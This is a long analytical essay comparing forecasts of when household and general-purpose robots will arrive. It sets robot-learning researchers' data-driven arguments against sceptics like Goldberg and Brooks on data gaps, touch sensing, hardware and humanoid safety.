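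### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids one of these problems by repeatedly surveying a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also questions superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037.

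On that question, people chosen for their forecasting record expected faster progress than those chosen for their knowledge of AI. The panel's coffee and dishwasher scenario gives no median date for either task, so it cannot show whether the first group also expected faster progress on robots.

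## Robot-learning researchers and the argument from data

Most of the AI researchers in these surveys have probably never trained a robot. The people who build generalist robot policies know the subject much better, and several of them have given dates in interviews. They also tend to have money at stake. Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman co-founded Physical Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.6 billion in 2025. Jim Fan co-leads a robotics group at NVIDIA, which sells chips and simulation tools to robot developers.

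### Levine's median of five years

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published on 12 September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine when a machine would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine, who is also a professor at Berkeley, preferred to talk about when robots would start doing useful work and learning from it. When Patel pressed him, he said such a machine was probably a single-digit number of years away. Patel asked whether that meant more than five, and Levine replied, "I think five is a good median," which puts the median in September 2030.

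Earlier in the conversation, Levine described the robot he wants. Its owner would tell it once to have dinner ready at six and do the laundry on Saturdays, and it would keep doing both, along with the shopping, for six months or a year. This is a harder standard than the terms of Manifold's household market.

A five-year median implies a chance of about 13 percent a year, or roughly 45 percent before 2030. Manifold's traders gave 53 percent that November on a question with easier criteria, so the co-founder of a robotics company was no more optimistic than they were. His median was about two years earlier than the Metaculus forecasters' median of August 2032.

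Levine may have been describing a good outcome rather than a true median. Just before he gave the number, he said a single-digit figure was reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky" and everything went more or less as planned. A median also has to allow for bad luck and failed plans. Levine declined to estimate what share of all physical work robots could do in five years.

### How other researchers' forecasts moved

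It is hard to draw a single date from Hausman's published statements. TBPN's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) summarises an April 2025 interview with him and his colleague Lachy Groom, held the day after the $\pi_{0.5}$ release. It mentions a "realistic 15-year timeline" and a target of 98 to 99 percent reliability before consumers get the company's robots. It is unclear what the 15 years cover, so they may not conflict with Levine's five.

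In Sequoia's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, from late 2025, Hausman recalled thinking it would take about five years for a robot to do something valuable in a commercial setting. The company had achieved this about two months before the recording. If the five years ran from its founding in 2024, the milestone came more than three years earlier than he had expected. However, he described this expectation only after the success, and people's memories of what they expected are often unreliable. He also said that homes might not be the best places to deploy robots yet, because they require so much generalization and raise privacy and safety concerns.

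Finn gave no date in two interviews in March 2025. *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (Brumfiel, 2025) quotes her as saying that there is "still a long way for the technology to go". In No Priors' *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn* (2025), she said she expected models to be much better within one to three years, but worried less about competitors than about nobody solving the problem. A robot that misses an object by a tiny distance fails completely, a physical constraint that image classifiers don't have.

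In Sequoia's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab* in 2024, Fan hoped for a "GPT-3 moment" in robotics within two to three years, though he called this "pure speculation". He also hoped for robots that help with laundry, dishes and cooking within a decade. According to Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, by 2026 he was calling a new type of model the GPT-2 moment for robotics. These models generate video predicting the next few seconds as they act. GPT-2 was the language model before GPT-3, so by his own comparison robotics was still one step short of the moment he had hoped for. In an interview for the investor series Radical Talks, he avoided precise dates but expected robots to succeed in factories and laboratories before homes.

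The clearest change of mind came from Benjie Holson, who works at Robust AI and devised the Robot Olympics tasks. He told Scientific American in mid-2026 that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thought they were at least six. Unlike most of these forecasters, he explained why. He had expected to wait much longer for a robot to do anything useful in a human space, even as a demonstration, and Physical Intelligence's results changed his forecast. His new lower limit, about 2032, is still later than Levine's median.

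| Person | Date | Forecast | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Fan | 2024 | Research breakthrough in 2 to 3 years, household help within a decade (both hopes) | NVIDIA |
| Chelsea Finn | March 2025 | No date, "still a long way" | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence |
| Karol Hausman and Lachy Groom | April 2025 | 15 years, coverage unclear | Physical Intelligence |
| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | Median of 5 years for a robot housekeeper | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence |
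| Karol Hausman | Late 2025 | Useful commercial work, once expected to take about 5 years, already achieved | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence |
| Benjie Holson | Mid-2026 | Home robots at least 6 years away, previously at least 15 | Robust AI |

The earliest of these forecasts dates from 2024, so none of them shows how RT-2 affected opinion in 2023.

### The deployment-data loop

Levine and Hausman expect progress to speed up once robots can do paid work. A model pretrained on web data starts with some common sense, and varied robot data helps it work in new places. Robots running the model can then do a few jobs well enough for customers to use them, and they send back more data as they work. Practice on those jobs makes the robots more reliable, so customers give them more work. Levine calls this a flywheel. Hausman thinks it will eventually supply far more data than the internet holds,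 at a negative cost, because the robots are paid for the work they do while collecting it.

The evidence that pretraining helps is strong. RT-2, which was pretrained on web data, did far better in unfamiliar conditions than a network of the same size without that pretraining. Levine adds that a current model can work out what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no driverless car could do in 2009.

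There is also good evidence that the variety of training data matters. Finn told No Priors that the data for $\pi_0$ came from only three buildings, and that her main aim was more diverse data, not just more of it. In the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests a month later, scores generally rose with the number of training locations, which supported her view. These tests are the best measurement of how data affects transfer to new homes, although they cover only four chores.

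Levine also mentions behaviour that nobody had planned. A laundry robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts, and when the second got in the way, it threw it back into the bin. Another stood a shopping bag upright after it tipped over. Levine suspects that an operator had picked up a fallen bag during data collection. He still considers the example valid because he expects a model with enough varied experience to combine old skills in new ways.

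But extra data of the same kind eventually stops helping. Hausman told Sequoia that performance on the company's espresso, laundry and box-building tasks levelled off when the company kept collecting demonstrations in the same way. Holson's impression is that each step towards generalization takes about ten times as much data. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 years if a developer's data doubles every year, and 2.1 years if it triples. A robot three such steps away from being useful in most homes would need six to ten years. The number of steps is a guess, but the calculation shows why even fast growth in data might not bring a household robot by 2030.

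Early deployments have started to supply training data. Physical Intelligence's model packed warehouse orders faster after the company added data from its customer Ultra to the pretraining. But that data helped with the same job that had produced it, while household robots need data from paid work to help with chores that nobody has yet paid a robot to do.

Patel objected that companies have deployed language models very widely, yet he saw no obvious flywheel. Levine answered that one already exists, since people study how a model behaves and then adjust it. He thinks robots have a small advantage because their mistakes are easier to notice. A chatbot user may never discover that an answer was wrong, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious and the robot can try again.

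The last part of the argument, that practice raises reliability, has the most direct support. Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ worked more than twice as fast on the three tasks after training on its own attempts and on human corrections. Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg described an espresso robot that pressed the coffee grounds so hard it almost lifted itself off the table. It learned to press gently from 30 to 50 corrected attempts. In another case, the cardboard sheets in a new delivery stuck together, and a robot learned to separate them before building a box.

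These improvements don't transfer easily between tasks. When the interviewer asked whether learning to press coffee better helped the robot fold boxes, Springenberg said that in this case it did not. Developers can use the same procedure on every problem, but they may have to repeat it for each one. Data from other tasks did improve the part of the system that predicts whether an attempt will fail. It could sometimes detect a badly angled coffee filter 30 or 40 time steps before the robot failed to insert it.

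### Self-driving cars as a counterexample

Driverless cars also improved with data from the road, and they took far longer than their makers promised. Levine replied to Patel that perception was much worse in 2009, when Google began its project, than in 2025. He also thinks household mistakes are easier to learn from than driving mistakes. A parent might let a child wash dishes alone and risk breaking some, but would never let a child learn to drive without help.

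Hausman likewise said that many tasks are fine at 95 percent reliability. His example was a robot that folds every hundredth item imperfectly, which is 99 percent. The comparison with cars probably exaggerates the wait for laundry robots, since a crumpled shirt harms nobody. It is a fairer guide for a robot that cooks or carries glass around a house with children.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

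The best-known argument against a quick arrival came from Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, published in the journal *Science Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset anyone had reported contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, a robot dataset of the same size would take

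$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{years of data}}{1\ \text{year of data per year}} = 100{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Goldberg does not list his conversion rates, but he cites a post by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence. A calculation from ordinary reading speed gives a similar answer. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years, a plausible amount of training text for a large language model. A year of robot data is 8,760 hours, close to the 10,000 hours used to train $\pi_0$.

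Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He uses the 100,000-year figure to show that teleoperation at the 2025 rate cannot supply enough data, not to forecast when those robots will arrive. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions that collection continues at that rate and that robots need as much data as language models.

| Data needed | How developers collect it | Time needed |
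|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | One year of data per year, as Goldberg assumes | 100,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 5.5 years of data per year, the average at Goldberg's company Ambi Robotics | 18,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 10,000 robots, teleoperated 3 hours a day | 80 years |
| 100,000 years | 10,000 robots, working 16 hours a day | 15 years |
| 100,000 years | One year of data in the first year, doubling every year | 17 years |
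| 100,000 years | One year of data in the first year, tripling every year | 11 years |
| 100 years | One year of data per year | 100 years |
| 100 years | One year of data in the first year, doubling every year | 7 years |

The constant rate is the weaker of the two assumptions. $\pi_0$ used about 10,000 hours of data in October 2024, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 used more than 100,000 in July 2026, a tenfold rise in 21 months. If that pace continued, the largest dataset would reach 100,000 years in about 2033. But two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and early increases cost the least.

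Money would become a limit well before then. Jacob Rintamaki, whose essay on robot reliability appeared in early 2026, puts the price of high-quality real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour. At those prices, 100,000 years of it would cost $35 billion to $53 billion. The $1.07 billion that Physical Intelligence had raised by 2025 would buy about 2,400 years at $50 an hour, even if the company spent it on nothing else. Developers who want to match the language datasets therefore need cheaper data or customers who pay for the robots' time.

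Nobody knows whether robots need that much. When Patel asked Levine how his company's data compared with internet-scale pretraining data, Levine suggested a better comparison was the datasets used to train models on both images and text, for which he recalled a gap of 10 to 100 times. This gap is at least a thousand times smaller than Goldberg's, partly because the two men compare different things. Levine also said it was reasonable to infer that robots need about as much experience as language models, which supports Goldberg. But he thinks it is more useful to ask how much data a robot needs before it can start paid work.

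The $\pi_{0.5}$ results suggest that the data requirement is lower, at least for simple chores. The wheeled robots supplied only about 400 hours of household data, and much of the model's ability came from the rest of the training mixture. A language model also has to learn about history, law and chemistry, but a robot can get most of that from web pretraining or do without it. But the $\pi_{0.5}$ robot was far from reliable, and the last few percentage points of reliability may require most of the data.

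### Simulation, human video and working fleets

Simulation could easily supply that much data. Pulkit Agrawal, a robotics researcher at MIT, told Brumfiel that three hours of simulation can produce 100 days of data, 800 times faster than real time. At that speed, 125 simulators could generate 100,000 years of data in one year. Fan claims simulators can run up to 10,000 times faster than real time.

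The difficulty with simulation is accuracy. Goldberg points out that grasping depends on friction and on tiny deformations where the gripper meets the object, and that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. Hausman disagrees with Goldberg about much else but agrees on this. He says that a developer simulating walking mainly has to model the robot's own body, and only once, whereas simulating the handling of objects requires a model of everything the robot might touch. A programmer would have been unlikely, for example, to put the sheets of cardboard that stuck together in a simulator.

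Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of what he says language models used. But the videos don't record forces or motor commands, and he does not expect software to recover precise finger movements from them in the foreseeable future. In March 2025, Matthew Johnson-Roberson of Carnegie Mellon University also doubted that 20 hours of video from a wearable camera could teach a robot anything sensible about how to move.

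NVIDIA has since used a thousand times as much data. Humanoid Guide reports that the company's EgoScale project pretrained a model on 20,000 hours of first-person human video with no robot data, then added 50 hours of recordings from sensor gloves and 4 hours of teleoperation. Its summary says the robot could sort cards and handle syringes but gives no success rates. If these skills are reliable, developers may need far fewer robot hours than Goldberg's calculation assumes. Fan says a teleoperated robot yields only about three hours of data a day, which gives him a practical reason to want this approach to work.

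Goldberg prefers data from working robots. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is about seven seconds per package, and most of the data must be repetitive. A robot probably learns less about homes from 22 years of sorting than it would from a few weeks in 100 different kitchens. The data still helped Ambi develop a machine that stacks packages, a related but quite different skill.

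Goldberg and the founders of Physical Intelligence both believe in the deployment-data loop, but they disagree about how to build the first robots good enough to start it. Goldberg would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as programs that use geometry to plan an arm's path, because engineers can test and repair each part separately. Ambi's machines work this way and drop a package only a few times an hour. Hausman argues that earlier robots broke down at the links between such parts, and that built-in rules limit what a model can learn later.

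Current results partly support each side. The combined approach has a longer commercial record on narrow jobs, but Goldberg told Brumfiel that his own package system couldn't handle a pile of clothes. Physical Intelligence's single model can fold clothes and make coffee. The Robot Report describes a second *Science Robotics* article, in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise the wider dispute over data versus engineering.

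Goldberg has a commercial interest as well, since his conclusion favours the kind of robot his company sells. His position seems to have changed little as the models improved. He gave a version of the talk in April 2024, before $\pi_0$ existed, and was still making the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), nine months after the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests.

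### Forecasts that are due or nearly due

Levine told Patel in September 2025 that he hoped a robot would be "out there" within one or two years, meaning one that was good enough at something people really want to actually do it for them. His company's model met that description by February 2026, when it was folding laundry at a dry cleaner's and packing orders for a warehouse customer. The laundry robot still needed human help 8 percent of the time, but Levine had not set a minimum level of performance.

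The two to three years Fan forecast end in 2026 or 2027. He defined the breakthrough as a model understanding verbs such as "open" in general and producing the right movement for each object, whether a door, a window or a bottle. No model has yet done this in a published test, and the models in Nguyen and colleagues' blind tests of autumn 2026 failed at most tasks they had not practised.

Rintamaki made the boldest dated claim in *The One Nine Thesis*, writing that robotic manipulation "could be human speed" by the end of 2026, with at least 90 percent general-purpose reliability in the real world. He acknowledged that robots were nowhere near this and that the tests for it were primitive. Because he wrote "could", a miss would not strictly prove him wrong.

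Rintamaki argued that developers could increase many kinds of input at once. He cited the humanoid maker 1X, which had used 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and thought such quantities could grow more than a hundredfold within the year. Judging by Xiaomi's 100,000 hours, he was about right on the amount of data. General reliability has not kept up. Even at the easier tasks, the models in the 2026 blind tests succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts, and they would have to do almost three times as well to reach 90 percent. In February, robots were still typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. With weeks left, the claim could come true only if a private system is far better than anything its developer has submitted to an independent test.

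## Classical roboticists and the argument from touch, hardware and deployment

Rodney Brooks has published dated forecasts about robots since 2018, the longest record among the sceptics. His forecasts began five years before RT-2, so unlike the interviews with robot-learning researchers, they can show whether VLAs changed his mind.

### Brooks's predictions from 2018 and 2025

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, made forecasts because he thought people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and a few add a latest date. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, repeated the robot predictions with his original comments. In the comment on hands, he had written that widely deployed robot hands had not improved in 40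 years, despite some impressive laboratory demonstrations.

| Prediction | Dates | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available (2018) | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter (2018) | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
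| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks (2018) | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks settled it early, in his own favour |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door (2018) | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Brooks settled it early, in his own favour |
| Deployable dexterity still "pathetic compared to human hands" (2025) | Beyond 2036 | Open |

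VLAs did not make Brooks more optimistic. In January 2023, half a year before RT-2, he wrote that "Dexterity is a long way off", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*. In March 2025, five months after $\pi_0$, he made the forecast in the last row of the table. He published it in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, alongside a warning that walking humanoids would remain too unsafe to be near people without new types of mechanical systems. If Brooks used "dexterous hands" in 2018 to mean something close to human ability, his earliest date for them has moved from 2030 to at least 2036.

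Brooks has since made his 2025 forecast harder to test. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) added that the dexterity of deployed robots might improve markedly within ten years and still be pathetic. He did not define "pathetic" with a number, so robot hands could become several times better without proving him wrong.

Brooks's 2018 dates are less pessimistic than his tone suggests. His earliest date for an expensive robot that can get around a home is 2030, and Levine's median for a robot housekeeper is September 2030. The Metaculus median of August 2032 for a reliable household robot falls inside Brooks's window for dexterous hands. A forecaster could accept all of these dates. But Levine's median conflicts with Brooks's 2025 forecast, because a robot that runs a house as well as a person probably needs better hands than Brooks expects before 2036.

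### His two reviews in 2026

In the January scorecard, Brooks reported that suction grippers had become much better than any jointed robot hand at picking objects from jumbled piles. Jointed hands had improved very slowly, and learning methods had not sped up their progress. He also wrote that no laboratory had shown a home robot that could cope with clutter and "even a single step". Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigated homes impressively but could not handle steps.

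In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled the predictions about elder care and parcels 18 months early because he had seen no real progress after eight of the ten years he had allowed. For elder care, he said, nobody had a repeatable demonstration of even one task, such as helping someone out of bed. A stricter grader would have waited for the date, but the conclusion is hard to fault. A company would have to test such a robot on frail people before selling it, and 18 months is very little time to do that without a solid demonstration.

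Brooks also wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home-robot products were "in real danger", because the laboratory demonstration did not exist yet. Taken literally, a missing demonstration makes "no earlier than 2030" safer, so Brooks evidently thinks of 2030 as roughly when the product should arrive and worries that he was too optimistic. His rules from 2020 partly allow for this. He marks a "no earlier than" date green if the event has not happened before that date, but may change the colour to pale blue if it still has not happened years later.

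### How much his record proves

Anyone who had said "no earlier than 2100" about every robot would have a perfect score today, so Brooks's run of green dates needs a comparison. Suppose his dates mean a 10 percent chance of earlier arrival, and an optimist in 2018 gave the same events 50 percent. Each time the event fails to happen, the odds in favour of Brooks's view rise by a Bayes factor of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8$$

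The outcomes of Brooks's three robot predictions, about home navigation, elder care and parcels, are not independent, because the same weak hands and unsteady legs hold all three back. The combined factor favoring him over the optimists of 2018 therefore lies somewhere between 1.8, the factor for a single prediction, and about 5.8, the product if the outcomes were independent. Against a moderate who had given each event 20 percent, the combined factor is at most 1.4. The record is fair evidence against the optimists but very weak evidence for deciding between Brooks and a moderate.

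Brooks's predictions that something will happen by a given date are a better test, and they have tended to be too optimistic. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory in use in 2025 and regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and he now concedes that he was too hopeful about both. The prediction to check for dexterous hands is therefore that they will arrive by 2040, although he wrote "I hope!" beside that date.

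Brooks's definitions have also shifted. His 2018 wording for the home robot requires only that it can get around. In his January 2026 scorecard he excluded small four-legged robots, saying that their flailing legs are unsafe near children and that they can do nothing in a home except scramble about. Neither condition appears in the 2018 wording, and a laboratory demonstration does not have to be safe for children. The exclusion has some merit, because a robot that scrambles over toys is not finding its way around them. But Brooks grants in the same scorecard that a four-legged robot might manage stairs. If someone filmed one touring a series of cluttered homes, a judge who followed the 2018 wording could well rule against him.

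He moved the other way on driverless taxis. Since 2025 he has given the grade "hemming and hawing" to technology that looks like what companies promised but relies on human helpers in the background. Waymo's cars, for example, get remote advice, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. In July 2026 he nevertheless agreed to count such services as driverless taxis when judging his forecast that 50 large US cities would not have them before 2028, which made it easier to prove him wrong. By the standard behind his grade, a household robot with remote operators would earn its maker little credit, however well it sold.

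His tables also differ on the date of the first driverless taxi service in a major city. It is "no earlier than 2022" in the January 2020 table and 2021 in the July 2026 table, although he describes the later table as showing the original dates. This is probably a copying error.

### What a hand can feel

Brooks gave his reasons in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He has a commercial interest in the subject because his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors who expect humanoids to take over most jobs in two years have asked him why it bothers with wheeled ones.

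He starts with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she takes four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and fumbling to turn it the right way round, though she can still feel the rest of her fingers and sense the forces in her muscles.

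The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. They come in four types, which differ in whether they respond briefly to a change in pressure or keep responding, and in whether they cover a small or large patch of skin. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

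A video of someone lighting a match shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Brooks mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which had announced that they would train humanoids from videos of people at work. He considers teleoperation only slightly better, citing a list of its limitations from his colleague Benjie Holson, who devised the Robot Olympics. Operators get no standard feedback about force at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and have no sense of touch. Holson guessed from videos that the robots were accurate to within about 1 to 3 cm. These limitations don't matter with towels and T-shirts, which tolerate imprecise handling.

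Brooks also argues more generally that the success of learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models depended on engineers first putting the data in a suitable form. A speech recogniser, for example, may receive sound in overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, already split into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had worked out long before which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back, so in Brooks's view nobody knows what data to give the learning system.

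He also doubts that developers are training robots to learn the right thing. A typical learned policy goes straight from the current sensor readings to the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then lift", and use touch to adjust it as they go. In January 2026 he said he was confident, for at least the next ten years, that developers were collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He was less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

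Readers raised some good objections in the comments below the essay. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that humanoid makers promise robots that can do everything people can at the same speed. Another reader asked whether a robot at half or a third of human speed might still be useful. Brooks answered that he was not arguing about speed, which is hard to reconcile with his first reply. Speed also matters in the match experiment, where the woman with numbed fingertips did light the match but took four times as long. That would be within the limit of Manifold's household market, which allows a robot five times as long as a person. But she could draw on a lifetime of practice with touch, which a robot trained on video lacks.

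A third reader pointed out that sceptics had once thought no machine could master language from text alone, without access to the things that words refer to. Brooks himself describes the success of language models as this kind of surprise. That is a reason to be wary of arguments about what a network cannot learn from incomplete data, though it doesn't show that cameras are enough for dexterity.

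### What camera-only successes change

By the end of 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots had turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. Both results weaken Brooks's essay. Holson's estimate of 1 to 3 cm accuracy no longer held for the best systems, because putting a key in a lock requires much finer accuracy. Brooks had also written that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough to infer how to be dexterous". It was enough for a key and a lock in plain view, perhaps because the effects of a force are often visible on camera. For example, a key stops moving when it hits the edge of the lock, and peanut butter spreads or tears the bread. In January 2026 Brooks accepted that purely visual training might work for suction grippers, where the soft cup handles the contact.

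The argument from touch is much stronger for tasks where the camera can't see. Brooks's example is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart by feel and pulling out the right one. Homes have many such jobs, from finding a plug behind a sofa to feeling whether a pan is clean under the suds. The key demonstration didn't test any of them. The Robot Olympics results also support Brooks's separate argument about hardware, because the gripper ruled out two of the gold tasks.

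The results don't contradict his forecast about hands either, since the robots used two-fingered grippers, which have existed since the 1960s, instead of hands. But the successes make that forecast less relevant to housework. If a robot can fold laundry and load dishes with grippers, a family could have a useful machine long before anyone sells a good artificial hand.

The $\pi_{0.5}$ robot did chores in three real homes it had never entered, but it moved on wheels, worked in kitchens and bedrooms, and climbed no steps. Brooks's prediction covers steps and almost any US home, so he is still right that no robot has yet demonstrated this. In July 2026 he dismissed the homes in humanoid videos as movie sets with wide walkways and no people in them. That may be a fair description of the humanoid makers' videos, but not of home-robot research in general, since the $\pi_{0.5}$ and RoboColosseum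 tests both included real homes.

### Why a bigger robot falls harder

Brooks's safety argument concerns how walking humanoids keep their balance and doesn't depend on how they learn from data. When a humanoid starts to tip, powerful motors push energy into its legs. The next few steps absorb that energy if the robot recovers, but if it falls, its metal legs are still moving fast and hit whatever is nearby.

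Small humanoids feel safe to stand beside, but the danger rises quickly with size. A robot scaled up by a factor $s$ in every direction has $s^3$ times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its motors must supply $s^3$ times the energy for the same acceleration. At one and a half times the height this is $1.5^3 = 3.375$, and at twice the height it is 8. He does not include the greater height of the fall. The energy of a fall is $mgh$, where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is gravity and $h$ is the height of the robot's centre of mass, so it grows as

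$$s^3 \times s = s^4$$

which gives about 5 and 16 instead.

A 20 kg robot with its centre of mass 40 cm above the floor releases about 80 joules when it falls flat. An exact copy scaled up to twice the height weighs 160 kg and releases about 1,250 joules. Manufacturers use lighter designs, and a 60 kg robot of that height would release about 470 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly five metres. Much of that energy would go into the floor, so these figures are more useful for comparing robots than for predicting injuries.

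Brooks noted in January 2026 that many companies were introducing lightweight humanoids, and suspected they had reached the same conclusion. (He wrote that danger rises with the cube of weight, but by his own reasoning it rises with the cube of height.) Light robots can't carry much or hold up an elderly person who leans on them, which is a serious problem for companies that present elder care as a main reason to build humanoids.

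Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, partly because one of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids once fell much too close to him. An emergency stop doesn't solve the problem, because cutting the power can make a balancing robot fall. A commenter who appears to work for Agility replied that companies can keep humanoids in separate work areas for now. The commenter gave 24 months, or around autumn 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave such an area in industry. Brooks replied that he shouldn't expect it that soon.

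A household robot can avoid most of this danger by having wheels, but *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out that it then can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard. The safer design therefore fails Brooks's home-navigation test, though a family in a flat might not care.

### Hardware and the wait after a demonstration

According to Brooks, no one has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* describes the difficulty as combining flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability in one hand, and no robot hand matches a human hand in all four. Some robot hands have up to 27 separate joint movements, slightly more than a human hand, and some companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors do not survive heavy use.

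Brooks also expects little help from falling prices. Engineers made computing cheaper by shrinking the parts, but a robot that lifts real objects can't shrink much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, which might allow prices to be cut to a quarter. This estimate covers only savings from size, and mass production can also lower prices, as it already has for Chinese humanoids.

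In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, a talk given the same month as his essay, Brooks (2025) called this a golden age for robot deployments. Smartphones had made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters had done the same for motors and batteries, and a $3 processor could outperform the main computer of a robot from 15 years earlier. He expects the benefits to go to specialised machines, such as those that handle fruit or help a carer lift a patient.

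Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs more than ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it can earn money. In August 2026 he added that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake.

The rule doesn't fit his own predictions well. In 2018 he allowed only four years between the laboratory demonstration of a home robot and an expensive product. If the demonstration came in 2027, the rule would put a profitable product after 2037, seven years later than the date he published. Past products don't show which gap is more realistic, since robot vacuum cleaners took 19 years and warehouse picking arms took five.

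His criticism of humanoid companies' promises is stronger. In the January scorecard he cites a chief executive who expected humanoids in 10 percent of US households by 2030, and argues that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

### Where roboticists disagree

Brooks was once optimistic about humanoid robots. His group at MIT started building one in 1992, and he has published a slide from 1998 that he says is much the same as the sales pitch of today's humanoid companies. Deccan Herald's *robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that he used to predict robots "everywhere in our world". His scepticism comes from decades of building robots, but other people with similar experience have reached different conclusions.

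In May 2025, Ken Goldberg hosted a formal debate among six roboticists at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics and automation. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025) quotes the advance billing, "physics vs pixels, theory vs terabytes", which also asked whether home humanoids were overhyped. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presented the arguments that August. By one attendee's account, most of the audience leaned towards "false", but the motion had no deadline, so the vote is poor evidence about dates. Someone who expects data to solve robotics in 40 years would vote "true" and still agree with Brooks about the next ten.

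MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes a middle view, that robots will probably need both data and models and that nobody yet knows which will take the lead. In practice, many roboticists work with both. Debater Russ Tedrake became known for his work in control theory, the mathematics of steering a machine's motion. He now works at the Toyota Research Institute, whose large behavior model (LBM) team trains and tests generalist policies. His research has clearly moved towards learning, but without dated forecasts from before and after, we can't say how many years any change in his timeline amounts to.

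Pulkit Agrawal argues for large amounts of simulated data, but Brooks singles out his group at MIT for collecting the right kind of real data. An operator wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 cm from their own hand, and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the operator feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks first wrote that the glove also stimulated the operator's fingertips, but corrected this after a reader questioned it.

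Chris Paxton, the robotics researcher behind the blog itcanthink, has publicly disagreed with Brooks. 田 reports in *人形機器人沒未來？*, a Taiwanese press summary of the controversy, that more than a dozen people asked Paxton for his opinion soon after Brooks's essay appeared. On his blog, *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that access to data is changing the field whoever wins the debate. But the blog's report on the Atlanta conference, *ICRA 2025 was bigger and more serious*, describes a welcome shift in emphasis from massive models toward new hardware.

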